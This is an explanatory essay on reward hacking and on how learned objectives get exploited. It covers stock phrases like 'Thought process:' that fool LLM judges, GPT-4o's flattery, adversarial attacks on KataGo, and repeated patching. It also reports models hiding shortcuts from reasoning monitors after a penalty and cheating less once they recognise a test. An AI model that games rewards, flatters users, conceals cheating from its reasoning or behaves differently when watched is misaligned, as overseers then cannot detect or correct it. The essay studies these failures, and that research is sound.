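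*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Reinforcement learning made apologies more and more common until training collapsed. The paper gives no figures, so the case shows that a single superficial feature can ruin a training run, but not how often this happens.

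The best-known incident occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The following month, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

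It is hard to say how much of this came from exploiting errors in the reward model. If users give more thumbs-up to flattery, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward flattery too, and the error is in treating the ratings as the goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both possibilities. People's preferences depend on many things, and a reward model reduces them to one number. That number reflects easily recognised features, such as politeness and length, better than it reflects truthfulness, and those features are usually easier for a model to produce.

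### Judges that read the answer

A newer kind of reward model is a chatbot that reads a question, a reference answer and a model's response, then writes "yes" or "no" depending on whether the response matches the reference. Such a generative judge has a much easier task than a reward model that must assess quality without a reference. It can still fail badly, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many consisted only of an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, consistently marked these as correct.

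Zhao and colleagues then tried ten nearly empty answers, such as a single space or a single colon, on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted them 66% of the time on average, the Qwen judge 51%, and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time. But the stronger judges did worse on some other material. On one set of harder open-ended questions, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 11% of the time. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones, and asking a judge to reason step by step did not reliably help.

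All of these judges are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better. How much better they need to be depends on the model in training. With a yes-or-no reward, the average reward for a stock phrase is the rate at which the judge accepts it, and the average reward for an honest attempt is roughly the model's success rate. If the judge accepts "Thought process:" 67% of the time and the model solves half of the problems, the phrase gets more reward than an honest attempt, so training will tend to make it more common. At an acceptance rate of 1%, the phrase would get more reward only on problems that the model almost never solves, but those are also the problems on which developers most need an accurate reward. Zhao and colleagues brought the acceptance rate close to zero by training their own judges on 20,000 truncated answers labelled as wrong, although their test used ten known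 phrases rather than a new search for weaknesses.

Some developers avoid learned rewards wherever they can. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a reasoning model on maths, code and logic using only fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running a program on test cases. DeepSeek's stated reasons are that neural reward models are susceptible to exploitation during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. With fixed rules, DeepSeek could train for 10,400 steps, and accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

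DeepSeek used learned rewards in a later version of the model for general helpfulness and safety, which fixed rules couldn't score. It introduced preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to exploitation. The step counts, 10,400 with fixed rules and 400 with preference-based rewards, give a rough idea of how much longer DeepSeek was willing to train against a rule than against a learned score. They don't measure the size of the effect, because the report doesn't compare the two kinds of reward on the same task.

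A reward for reasoning can also go wrong when no part of it is learned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. Because the designers had specified the wrong goal, the model became better at looking thorough, and its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

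*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much larger drop, in a model trained on legal questions against a proxy reward. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers contained more citations and far more legal jargon, and were on average 86 words longer. Accuracy fell early in training, from 50% to 33% on a smaller test between steps 15 and 45 of 476. Both cases measure accuracy against known answers, so they don't share the weakness of a gold model. But people chose to write about these cases because they went wrong.

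### Errors that do no harm

A wrong score doesn't always make training worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter in policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. They studied a simplified model with a single prompt. If $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its learned score and $V$ the average score of all answers weighted by their probabilities, then in the simplest case the quantity that determines the answer's probability (its logit) changes at the rate

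$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

An error in an answer's score is usually harmless if the score is still below the average, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. The exception is the best answer, which training ought to make more likely.

An error also has little effect if the answer is very improbable at the start, since its effect is multiplied by $\pi(y)$. Optimisation can still find rare errors, because this guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. It requires the initial probability of the misjudged answers to be below a threshold that includes the factor $e^{-10B^2T}$, where $T$ is the training time and $B$ is the length of the longest vector that the model uses to represent an answer. An error that is rare enough to be safe in a short run may therefore not be safe in a longer one.

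More surprisingly, some errors help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model starts by giving them probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. With accurate scores, the average score $V$ is −0.62. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.016, while the mediocre answer's rises at 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The model soon produces the mediocre answer almost every time. Progress then nearly stops, because $V$ is close to 0.8 and the best answer has only a small advantage and an even smaller probability. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. Only the best answer then has an above-average score, so the model learns to produce it without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long.

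Rewards that give partial credit, as a checklist of criteria typically does, can lead a model to learn an easy criterion and ignore a hard one. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and a stricter one gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some further tests, the model learned both instructions quickly with half points and failed without them.

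If errors differ so much in their effects, counting them is a poor way to predict how training will go. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and found that the results correlated only weakly with how often each reward model ranked answers correctly. A revised measure that ignores errors on below-average answers usually predicted the results better, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Choosing the most accurate reward model may therefore produce a worse language model than choosing a less accurate one.

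## How does an exploited error differ from an ordinary software bug?

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that most entries were conventional search programs, but the winner was a neural network bred by simulated evolution, which makes random changes to a population of networks and copies the most successful ones. The network's encoding of moves allowed very large coordinates, and it evolved to move immediately to a square extremely far away. This won many matches because the opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

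The fault was an ordinary bug, because the rules allowed the move and a program that crashed on it broke its specification. A programmer could find the lines that enlarged the board and replace them with code that stored a list of occupied squares. Distant moves would then no longer crash the program.

The exploitation differed from an ordinary encounter with a bug because evolution made the crash routine. It copied whatever won, and a crash counted as a win. Programs that play near the existing pieces would practically never trigger the crash, however many games they played. The process needed no information about computer memory. The wide action space also mattered, because a network limited to nearby squares could not have made the move.

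### Accidents and opponents

Computer security researchers have long distinguished accidental failures from those an opponent causes. In 1995, Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrasted programming against an opponent with the more common task of programming "Murphy's" computer, where things go wrong by accident. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that a reliable program has to withstand random faults, while a secure one has to withstand somebody trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

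One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's main computers were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. Honest customers don't rewrite their cards, so honest use would never have revealed the flaw.

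Such flaws can go unnoticed for years even in very short programs. Needham had co-designed a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, in which two parties prove their identities. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only he can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them, and she sends his number back. Nobody noticed for 17 years that if Alice starts a session with a dishonest Charlie, he can relay messages between her and Bob and pass himself off to Bob as Alice. The fix is to include Bob's name in his reply, so that Alice can see that it didn't come from Charlie.

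When a system optimises against a learned objective, its own search selects any error that raises the score enough, much as a criminal selects any flaw that is profitable to exploit. Engineers can't simply block the search, because it also produces the system's useful results.

Making errors rarer can therefore help much less against a search than in ordinary use. If ordinary use triggers a bug once in a million operations, removing half of the inputs that trigger it halves the number of failures. In the earlier example of a search over ten million options, one in a million was badly overrated. Correcting half of these would only reduce the chance of finding one from 99.995% to 99.3%.

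### Specification, location, tests and repairs

An ordinary program usually has a specification, even if it is unwritten. A sorting program, for example, should return the numbers it received, in order. A learned objective has only its training examples and the judgments people would make about new cases. Training can run exactly as programmed and still produce a network that gives an enormous score to a film with a strange texture. Someone has to look at the film and judge it to call that score wrong.

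Programmers can also often trace a crash to a few lines of code, whereas the fault in a neural network may be spread over many weights. Researchers disagree about why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. Each overlap normally causes little interference, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that the interference adds up. Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that represented up to 100 features with 20 units. More overlap made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. Their evidence from a larger image classifier is indirect, because nobody can yet control the overlap there. If they are right, there is no faulty part to remove, and reducing the overlap leaves the network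 less capacity to represent features.

Tests can miss both exploited errors and ordinary bugs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that a hastily written program may pass its tests and still have bugs in areas they don't cover. It also describes a network that learned to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. The network made no errors on 10 million random points but still misclassified some other points on the spheres. A hand-written program that measured each point's distance from the centre would make no such errors.

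Selection can also favour programs that exploit the test used to screen them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with self-copying computer programs. To stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates later rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Passing the test was therefore no longer good evidence of how fast a program copied itself elsewhere.

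Repairs tend to have wider side effects in a network than in ordinary software, where adding a name to a message leaves the rest of a protocol much as it was. The standard repair for adversarial examples is adversarial training, which trains the whole network on altered images with their correct labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised a classifier's accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.1% to 87.8%, so the error rate roughly doubled. When the attacker could make changes twice as large, the repaired classifier's accuracy was only 14.2%.

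### Hand-written scores have the same problem

Exploitation also occurs without a learned objective. The bank's card system and the tic-tac-toe programs had no learned score, and Lehman and colleagues collected many more cases in which evolution exploited a hand-written score. They distinguish cases where the researchers asked for the wrong thing from cases where evolution exploited a bug in the software.

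GenProg, a program-repair system, shows what can happen when the request itself is wrong. It evolves changes to a faulty program until the program passes a set of tests. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests worked as written, but the programmers had forgotten to require that the output contain the original numbers.

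An aircraft-landing simulation had a real bug. Robert Feldt wanted to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft smoothly on a carrier's deck, and expected this to take many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulation scored the landing as perfectly gentle. Sensible landings would never have produced those forces. The experience contributed to a software testing method that uses search to look for bugs.

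Errors in hand-written rules aren't always easy to repair either. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested formula for the energy. The search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists changed the formula to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

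### Are learned errors malfunctions at all?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenge the comparison from another direction. They argue that networks are often fooled because they have learned something true. In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image $x$. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

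$$E[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$E\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs could help a network tell the two apart, even though a tiny change to the image can add or remove it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the network from using the texture.

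To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image just enough for a network to put it in a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when they had paired each class with a fixed wrong one, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

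Some of that information may have been visible to people. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. Robust features can't explain the result with fixed pairs, because the visible features there point to the wrong answer.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that the other kind of error also exists. Nakkiran altered images to fool one network while keeping ten similar networks correct. Standard attacks that fooled the first network also fooled a newly trained one 52.1% of the time, but Nakkiran's did so only 0.8% of the time. Training on Nakkiran's mislabelled images also taught a network almost nothing about real images. The first network had both kinds of error, and the search method determined which kind was found.

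In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile features would remain.

More recent measurements by Crawford and colleagues support this. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on one also changed the outputs of the others. With pixel changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the copies, which suggests that those attacks exploited quirks of that network. At 8/255, only 0.2% of successful attacks had little effect on the copies. A training method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights removed many of the quirks but left the shared features as easy to manipulate as before, and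 accuracy under the 3/255 attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Researchers still dispute how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns that look like noise should be called features, and *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later view that they may be shortcuts tied to one way of training. These experiments also concern image classifiers and tiny alterations, whereas a planner may make large changes. But the idea carries over fairly naturally to reward models. One that favours formatting, for example, may have learned a real pattern in what people prefer.

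Errors based on real patterns can be very reproducible, so a second network trained on similar data may well share them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* contrasts this with ordinary software, arguing that separately written programs seem unlikely to have the same bug. A commenter disagreed, having seen different people make the same mistake in programming puzzles.

### Differences of kind and of degree

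Most of the differences are matters of degree. Large programs also have faults that are hard to locate, tests that miss them and repairs that break something else, but these problems are usually worse in networks.

An exploited error differs in kind from an ordinary bug because options are selected by their scores. In ordinary use, an error in the score does not affect which options come up, but a search tends to pick the options that the score overrates. The same is true of hand-written scores, and of security flaws, where a person does the searching.

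The other difference in kind is whether anyone can complete the specification. When GenProg returned an empty list, a programmer could add the missing condition and have a full definition of sorting. Anderson and Needham treat such explicitness as a principle, advising designers to state their goals and assumptions and to put the necessary names in the messages. But nobody can write a full definition of "perceiving joy in nearby humans". This difference comes from the task, so it would remain even if someone wrote a crude formula for joy by hand.

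A system that searches against a learned score for such a task faces both difficulties at once. This helps to explain Byrnes's claim, in his 2023 reply to LeCun, that a reproducible example of the failure would not make it straightforward to patch. A programmer can see from a single crash of the tic-tac-toe program why every sufficiently distant move is dangerous. A film with a strange texture gives engineers a new labelled example, but they can't work out from it which other films the network overrates.

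## Does correcting the errors one by one work?

Engineers who saw such a film would probably change something and try again, without first working out what else the network overrates. Byrnes's 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". The engineers train a system and watch what it does. If they don't like it, they switch the system off, change the reward or the training environment, and train it again.

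Byrnes's example is a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to follow the course, but it collected more points by spinning in circles and hitting green blocks. They could add a reward for passing waypoints, or delete the blocks.

Byrnes considers the loop "a great approach for today" and expects it to keep working for some time. Researchers have built impressive reinforcement learning systems this way, although nobody has a general method for preventing such failures. Byrnes expects the loop to fail only when a system can plan around the people repairing it, so a successful repair today is not much evidence against that view.

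Designers can easily notice a burning boat and restart the game with almost no loss. Even then, correcting the score works only if the best option the search can find under the new score is one the designers like.

### Banning one drug at a time

Yudkowsky's Arbital article about the nearest unblocked strategy describes a long series of repairs that fail this condition. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. They add computing power, which expands its options, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin.

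When the AI becomes slightly smarter, it plans to use cocaine, so the programmers penalise every drug on the official list of banned substances. It then considers inventing a drug that isn't on the list. They penalise forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it. After they ban machines, it plans to pay people to do it. They ban involuntary drugging by anyone, except for beneficial treatment in psychiatric hospitals, and it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. They ban that too, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish.

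All seems well until the AI is capable enough to prevent further edits. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates. Yudkowsky's story is generous to the programmers, because until then they see every bad plan before the AI carries it out and can always change the goal.

The bans achieve so little because the search can switch to another bad plan that scores almost as well. Suppose the heroin plan scores 90, several hundred similar plans score between 80 and 89, and honest help scores 20. A penalty of 100 reduces the heroin plan to −10, but the search can then choose a plan that scores 89. Honest help gets the top score only after the programmers have pushed every bad plan below 20, including the ones they haven't thought of.

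Yudkowsky expects the problem when three conditions hold. The system must be searching for anything that satisfies some criterion, so that an option similar to the banned one may satisfy it too. The domain must be too complicated for people to be sure they have described all the similar options. And the system must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain, unlike in chess, where the rules define winning exactly. A boat race in a video game arguably doesn't meet the second condition, because there are a limited number of ways to collect points. That may be why a few repairs would be enough.

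A short description can also cover a very complicated set of cases. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely irregular boundary. Yudkowsky argues that "make people happy, but not in a weird, worthless way" likewise sounds simple to us but covers a complicated set of cases, and that a handful of labelled examples would be unlikely to convey it.

The story depends on the AI's options expanding between repairs, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the largest blind spot covers 0.1% of all options, the second largest a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on. Suppose also that engineers repair the largest ones first, perfectly and without side effects. After $k$ repairs, the remaining blind spots cover about $0.1\%/k$ of the options.

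| Blind spots repaired | Chance that a search of 1,000 options finds another | Chance that a search of 100,000 options finds another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

After a hundred repairs, the narrow search is fairly safe, but the wider search still finds an error more than half the time. In this example, a search ten times as wide requires about ten times as many repairs for the same risk. The exact ratio depends on the assumed sizes. In a domain with only a few blind spots, engineers could eventually repair them all.

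Something like Yudkowsky's story happened to the organisers of a naval wargame in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for it. Each fleet had to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders, and Eurisko used warships for this so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The rules allowed the swap, but players had used it only in desperation. From 1982 the organisers made swapping slower. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't make the rest of the fleet less agile.

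A commenter on the Arbital article agreed that this way of building an AI "looks totally doomed", but thought sensible developers would therefore avoid it and look for a design that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspected that he and the commenter really disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a wide range of options.

### Can a system learn what the patches are for?

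Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, suggests training a system to infer the purpose behind its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After several more colours, a person would easily see the point of the bans, and the system would be trained to see it too. Ideally, enough patches of different kinds would let it work out bans that nobody had written down, such as one on imprisoning small children. Armstrong presents this as an open question.

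Correcting some errors may fix others too, because networks often learn simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists vase colours. But the simplest pattern may be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "the button produces reward" is a simpler explanation than any account of why they press it.

Language models can pick up a general tendency from narrow examples. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In all the examples, cheating did only minor harm. After training, the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was larger for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably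 made generalisation easier.

The models in that experiment generalised from examples of cheating, so it didn't test whether they would generalise as well from examples of what to avoid. It still makes Armstrong's hope more plausible, because the models extended a pattern to cases with much higher stakes than any in their training.

A harder problem is that people write a patch only after they notice a failure, so a list of patches fits two rules equally well: "don't do harmful things" and "don't do harmful things that people will notice". Adding more patches of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity, which also appears in Byrnes's example of a critic trained only on lies that were caught. Armstrong recognises a version of the problem and asks whether the system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

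### Repairing a Go program

The most thorough test of repeated repair comes from the board game Go, in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the paper's authors learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

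The adversary otherwise plays weakly and loses to human amateurs. Its training searched possible games for positions that KataGo's network misjudges. This makes Go a good test of repairs to a learned evaluation, although here an opponent does the searching rather than the system that relies on the evaluation.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the rules limit what an opponent can do, KataGo is already superhuman, and people can easily teach a beginner how to defend against the cyclic attack.

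KataGo's developer began the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from hand-written examples of the cyclic attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, and its win rate rose to 92%.

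The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the repaired KataGo, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results of particular attacks. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

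| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | Further-trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same with more training, December 2023 | Further-trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more training, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
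| Trained on positions from the two attacks above, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | The same newly trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Further-trained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

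In every case some new adversary won often, and nearly all of them used another version of the ring. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The win rates don't form a simple trend, because the amount of search and the effort spent on each attack differ.

The versions of the ring differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. These differences are subtle to human players and don't make the attack harder for them to answer. The network seems to have learned a defence against each version without learning the general idea, even though its training contained many examples. This counts against Armstrong's proposal, at least for networks trained like KataGo, because amateurs readily understand what the patches had in common.

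The repairs helped, but much less when KataGo searched less. After the nine rounds, the newly trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original attack on the original program. At 256 visits, the new adversary won over 60% of games after about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired program.

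Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The researchers therefore think that faster generation of attacks, and a much larger collection of them, might eventually produce a fully robust Go program. These findings are compatible with the new adversary needing less than 5% of the computing power spent on the repaired program, because the program's total includes learning to play Go in the first place.

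*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with a more encouraging result, in which simulated humanoid robots played simple sports. In some of the games, an adversary could win by flailing on the ground without ever touching its opponent, because the sight of it made the opponent act badly. Training the opponent against this adversary fixed the problem and made it only slightly worse at ordinary games. When the attack was repeated, it found a new adversary that won by tripping the opponent. Gleave took this as a sign that the retrained robot was meaningfully more robust, since falling over another player is a more ordinary way to lose.

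### Retraining the reward model

Developers of language models can repair a reward model in a similar way. They optimise the language model, ask people to compare some of its new answers, retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons, and optimise the language model again. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The coverage bound explains why it should help. Let $D$ be the original training distribution and $\pi_1$ the optimised model. If half of the new training data come from each, the new distribution is

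$$D' = \tfrac12 D + \tfrac12 \pi_1$$

No answer is more than twice as probable under $\pi_1$ as under $D'$, so the reward model's average error on $\pi_1$'s answers is at most twice its average error on the new data:

$$E_{\pi_1}[e] \le 2\,E_{D'}[e]$$

The average error can no longer be low while the learned objective still has an error that $\pi_1$ exploits heavily. But the next round of optimisation produces a different model, $\pi_2$, and the bound does not rule out large errors on answers that $\pi_2$ gives often and both earlier sources gave rarely. Each round of retraining protects against the errors that the previous round of optimisation exploited, which is nearly enough if $\pi_2$ stays close to $\pi_1$.

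*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measured overoptimisation over several rounds of RLHF, using a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold one. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. The most reliable method was to restart each round from the original language model instead of continuing with the latest one, although this left less freedom to optimise. Restarting presumably helps because it discards any bad behaviour the model learned from earlier, worse reward models.

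The gold model here is a learned objective, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It also labels every answer consistently, whereas people may miss the same error round after round. Wang and colleagues warn of this possibility in their survey on reward hacking. When a language model and its evaluator are trained in response to each other, they can converge on shared blind spots, and further rounds make those blind spots more stable.

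### Repairs that hide the problem

A repair can also remove the signs of an error and leave the error in place. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to see whether a model is planning to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning.

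The run was small and produced no released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning.

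If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Of the first 100, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. Of the 126, about 46 were silent and 80 were open. On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about a tenth. Google concluded that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

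The penalty changed the measured behaviour, but the nearest unblocked strategy was to take the shortcut without writing about it. Byrnes had predicted something similar in 2025, arguing that early warnings of dangerous behaviour would do little good because the debugging loop would suppress them and everyone would think the problem was solved.

In the same exchange, though, Byrnes predicted that AI companies would soon fix the lying and cheating then common in OpenAI's o3, without new ideas. That seems to have happened at some companies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a test in which the safety firm Gray Swan ran each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios with an opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash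 cheated in 62.8%. The test doesn't show how the companies achieved the low rates, but a difference this large suggests that developers have a lot of control over how often their models cheat.

It is less clear how far such rates apply outside tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through another set of tests in which cheating was possible. The model hardly ever cheated in most of them, but in one it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it).

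peralice did this work in a couple of days, chose the test most likely to show a difference, and calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 did cheat less than its predecessor even without the added sentence, so the improvement is not only a matter of recognising tests. But it still exploited weaknesses in the grading of a separate programming task, about as much as another Anthropic model that cheated three times as often in the first set of tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, developers will see fewer of the failures they need for the next repair.

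### Rewards that users keep adjusting

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose making correction a permanent part of the system. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as profits, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine these quantities to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would then use the user's satisfaction as feedback to adjust the combination and correct any misalignment.

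Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable settings of the reward $r_\theta$, and $F$ for the user's feedback, it amounts to

$$\max_\theta\ F(\pi_\theta), \qquad \text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta]$$

The agent $\pi_\theta$ maximises the current reward, and the outer level searches for a reward whose agent pleases the user. In an interview, Silver applied this to the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He said the system would detect when the paperclips started to distress people and change its reward, but that making it safe would need a great deal of research. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* mentions their further argument that slow real-world processes, such as medical studies, would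 limit how fast things could go wrong.

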